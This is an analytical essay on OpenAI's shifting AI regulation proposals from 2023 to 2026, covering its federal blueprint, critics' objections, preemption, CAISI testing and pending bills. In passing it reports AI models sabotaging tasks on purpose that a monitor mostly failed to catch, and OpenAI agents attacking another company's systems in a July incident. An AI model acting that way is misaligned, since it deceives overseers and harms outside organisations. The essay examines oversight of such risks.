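The oversight OpenAI requested in 2025 was much weaker than what its leaders had proposed two years earlier. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most powerful AI models and have the power to revoke licenses. Later that month he, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and they proposed an international body, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the most capable systems and restrict their use.

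They wanted these controls only above a high capability threshold, and warned against applying similar standards to technology far below it. They also wrote that the most powerful systems needed strong public oversight, though they did not yet know how to design it.

### The two cases of November 2025

OpenAI returned to the subject in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published on 6 November 2025, nine days after it announced its research goals. It described two ways AI might develop. In the first, AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press or the internet, and society has time to adapt. OpenAI put the AI of the day in this category. It wanted almost all uses of such AI to face minimal new regulation, and it opposed a "50-state patchwork" of rules.

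In the second case, superintelligence arrives faster than society can adjust. OpenAI expected ordinary regulation to achieve little here. Companies would probably need to work closely with the executive branch and with agencies in several countries, particularly on bioterrorism and self-improving AI.

OpenAI's approach sensibly spares a customer service chatbot the rules meant for superintelligence, but it relies on someone noticing in time when the first case has turned into the second. OpenAI named no measurement to mark that change and no institution to declare it. It did ask companies and governments to report on AI's effects, such as those on jobs, but these appear only after people start using a system. An automated researcher could speed up several generations of models inside one company before employment figures changed. The public would also be unlikely to notice in time, because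 OpenAI expected daily life to "feel surprisingly constant" even as AI advanced rapidly.

Developers are better placed to notice, but they don't do so reliably. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that as AI surpasses people in more respects, it is becoming harder to tell exactly how capable it is. OpenAI was slow to understand the July incident.

Still, the premise partly held. Seven months after the November statement, OpenAI reported early signs of RSI and asked for mandatory testing. But the public knew about those signs because OpenAI chose to publish them, and six months later Congress was still debating bills. Governments could take years to build the institutions that would act on a warning, so it has to come early enough to give them that time.

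### The June 2026 blueprint

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, its blueprint for a federal law, on 2 June 2026. OpenAI argued that states had worked out common rules and that Congress should now adopt them for the whole country, an approach it called "reverse federalism." It based the blueprint on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

Developers would have to evaluate their models for severe risks, including hacking, weapons, loss of human control and progress toward RSI. They would also have to add safeguards, explain how they managed the remaining risk, hire an outside auditor every year and report critical safety incidents involving deployed models. OpenAI, which had asked for liability protection in 2025, now opposed "blanket safe harbors" and wanted enforceable consequences for companies that broke the rules.

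Once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, it would test the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend changes but not block a model. The developer would decide, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI also proposed that outside organizations certified by CAISI conduct periodic technical assessments of developers above certain capability thresholds. The assessors would look first at progress toward RSI, "highly capable internal deployments", security and internal monitoring, and would send their findings to CAISI.

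One demand survived from 2025. With the federal framework in place, Congress would preempt state laws on the same frontier safety risks.

### Objections to the blueprint

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, called the blueprint highly reasonable and said he would seriously consider a similar deal. Most of his worries were about what Congress and the administration would do with it. He thought million-dollar fines would not change the behavior of companies this large, and doubted that a billion-dollar fine would on its own. An administration might enforce the law selectively or not at all. Congress would also be starting from state laws that were already compromises and would probably weaken them further, and people might then treat the problem as solved.

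He was most wary of preemption, because if Congress blocked all state laws on frontier risk in exchange for modest transparency rules and then never acted again, states could not fill the gaps. He would accept preemption of state rules that duplicate specific federal ones, which seems the right limit on preemption.

In a provision-by-provision reading of the blueprint, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objected to its order of events. Congress can end state rules as soon as it passes a law, but there is no agreed way to measure RSI or loss of control, and few organizations are qualified to assess either. State law could disappear years before its replacement works. OpenAI partly addressed this by proposing preemption only once the framework was in place, but "in place" could mean that Congress has enacted a framework that doesn't work yet. Congress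 could solve this by keeping each state rule in force until the federal rule that replaces it is operating.

Khan also criticized the deadline. CAISI is most likely to miss it when it has too many models to test, so the requirement would be weakest at those times. But without a deadline, an agency could block a model simply by never finishing its tests. A single fixed extension, close to what Khan suggests, would prevent that almost as well without automatically releasing an untested model.

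Her objection about measurement is harder to fix. CAISI would develop its RSI measures with the companies, partly from data they supply, and whoever defines the measure strongly influences what counts as dangerous. Khan accepts that government needs the companies' expertise. But she argues that CAISI should keep the final say, and that the government could do the assessments itself because there are only about five frontier developers.

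Khan and Mowshowitz differ most over the lack of a power to block. Khan considers this the weakest point for catastrophic risks, because neither disclosure nor liability can undo a catastrophe. Mowshowitz thinks that if a test result were alarming enough, the government would step in whatever the statute said, and the companies would cooperate. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) offers some support for his view, describing a December bill that requires approval before release as in effect formalizing what the Trump administration already does. But Mowshowitz's argument assumes that officials see the alarming result in time, which is much less likely if the company never plans a release.

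### What OpenAI asked for in September 2026

In September, Pachocki extended the demand for mandatory rules to development. He wanted governments to turn voluntary commitments, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development". Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. Until shared bars existed, he expected and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

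Three days later, Lehane called for mandatory national rules for the handful of companies at the frontier. He wrote that governments should set shared standards for when development should slow or stop, and that meeting them should take priority over increasing capability. Under his proposal, developers would also have to monitor their models for misaligned behavior and demonstrate that their safeguards work.

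The blueprint required incident reports only for deployed models, so it might not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the July attack. Lehane's position on disclosure closed this gap. Lehane wanted companies to notify any organization if a model in development or testing bypassed the organization's security and got into protected systems or data.

He had also changed his mind about the states and now wanted them to "fill the vacuum and raise the bar" until Congress acted. OpenAI supported the three state laws behind the blueprint. Lehane endorsed four more California bills, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, chatbots for minors and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. He did not mention preemption, but he still presented the blueprint as the path to a federal law. OpenAI's support for state rules on frontier safety may therefore last only until Congress passes one.

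Neither Lehane nor Pachocki said how high a safety bar should be. A serious one could restrict OpenAI immediately. For example, regulators might require a monitor to catch 95 percent of cases in which a model does badly on purpose, but the monitor in OpenAI's Astra tests caught less than 11 percent.

### A researcher that OpenAI never releases

The three sets of proposals would treat OpenAI's automated researcher differently if the company finished it in March 2028, used it to develop the next models and never offered it to the public.

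| Proposal | What would trigger scrutiny | Who would see the evidence | Who could stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 plan | OpenAI's decision to volunteer | Federal testers, if OpenAI volunteers | OpenAI |
| June 2026 blueprint | A periodic assessment | A certified assessor, then CAISI | OpenAI |
| September 2026 statements | A safety bar for continued development | Auditors, agencies or international bodies | OpenAI, plus any enforcer that the law empowers |

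CAISI's own test under the blueprint would never take place, because it applies only before public release. The periodic assessments would cover the researcher, which is a large improvement on 2025, but they might come too late. OpenAI did not say how often they should happen. If they were annual, and a new generation of models took a year in 2024, the researcher could help produce five generations between assessments at the fivefold pace that OpenAI's framework treats as Critical. Requiring an assessment before any major internal use would avoid this problem.

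The September statements would also change what happens when the evidence is unclear. For example, the researcher might pass its safety tests but write down too little of its reasoning for monitors to follow. Under the blueprint, the assessor would report the uncertainty to CAISI and the work could continue. Under a safety bar, OpenAI would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before continuing, so the uncertainty would be a reason to stop.

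That is the biggest advance in the September position, but its effect depends on who enforces it. An auditor can refuse to certify a system, but OpenAI would have to stop only if the law required certification before it could continue. Neither Pachocki nor Lehane settled who should have the power to make it stop.

### Why OpenAI changed its position

Lehane wrote that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of the California bills in the past and reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities". This explanation is plausible because, between the 2025 proposals and his essay, OpenAI's agents had begun to do research tasks lasting several days, and some had attacked another company.

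Another reading is that OpenAI expected rules anyway and wanted to shape them. SB 53 was already law when OpenAI made it a basis for the blueprint. Two days after the blueprint appeared, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In July they introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act. The day after Lehane's essay, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Lehane endorsed the four California bills after the legislature had passed them, so his support could affect only Newsom's decision to sign.

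Model capabilities alone also do not explain the form of the blueprint, because Anthropic was building comparable models and reached a different conclusion about who should decide on releases. Khan notes that eight days after OpenAI published the blueprint, Anthropic proposed a testing system in which the government could block or reverse a release.

The blueprint fits the second reading better, because much of it repeated rules that states had already adopted, and it added preemption. The September statements fit Lehane's explanation better. Mandatory bars on continued development would restrict OpenAI's own research, and a company that only wanted to soften the coming rules would have little reason to ask for such bars. Even so, the idea of stopping development was already familiar in Washington. The original FRONTIER Act would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend development of a model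 that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. OpenAI's position on a specific bill that lets someone else stop its work would be a better test of its motives.

### Congress and the White House accord

OpenAI has so far supported only parts of the FRONTIER Act, including independent audits, as Lehane told lawmakers on 15 September. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the company's first support for a federal mandate of that kind, although the blueprint had already called for one in principle. The bill would also require large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

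OpenAI endorsed three other federal bills that week, on biological data and AI-related biological threats (CINA Radio, *OpenAI Backs Bills In US Congress On AI, Biological Weapon Threats*, 2026). Lehane had urged Congress to act before it adjourned, but by 17 September none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

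The White House moved faster by relying on voluntary commitments. On 29 September leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump, and in early December his AI task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Reuters named OpenAI among the six companies involved. The accord may put auditors inside companies long before a statute could. But it has the same weakness as OpenAI's 2025 plan, because a company could ignore it without breaking the law.

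On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed standards for the industry in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and wrote that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. According to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), Altman added on X that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved.

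Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He is right that a limit that can always rise is not a ceiling, but it could still slow development considerably if someone other than the developer judged whether the safeguards were sufficient. He also notes that OpenAI pointed to perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, as a way to measure progress. On its own, perplexity could miss improvements from better tools or reinforcement learning that do not make an automated researcher much better at predicting text.

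The same day, Anthropic announced that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model internally to improve future ones. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Pachocki had hoped for voluntary slowdowns like these, though two weeks is a short time to discover that a model is unsafe.

By 4 December Congress had three stronger proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a bipartisan draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws. They differ from the blueprint on both points, which are among its main terms. OpenAI's September endorsement of audits does not imply support for either change.

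The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with an automated researcher used only inside the company. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal use and public release. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if the draft had become law on 4 December, those measures would have begun in June 2028, three months after OpenAI's target date for the automated researcher.
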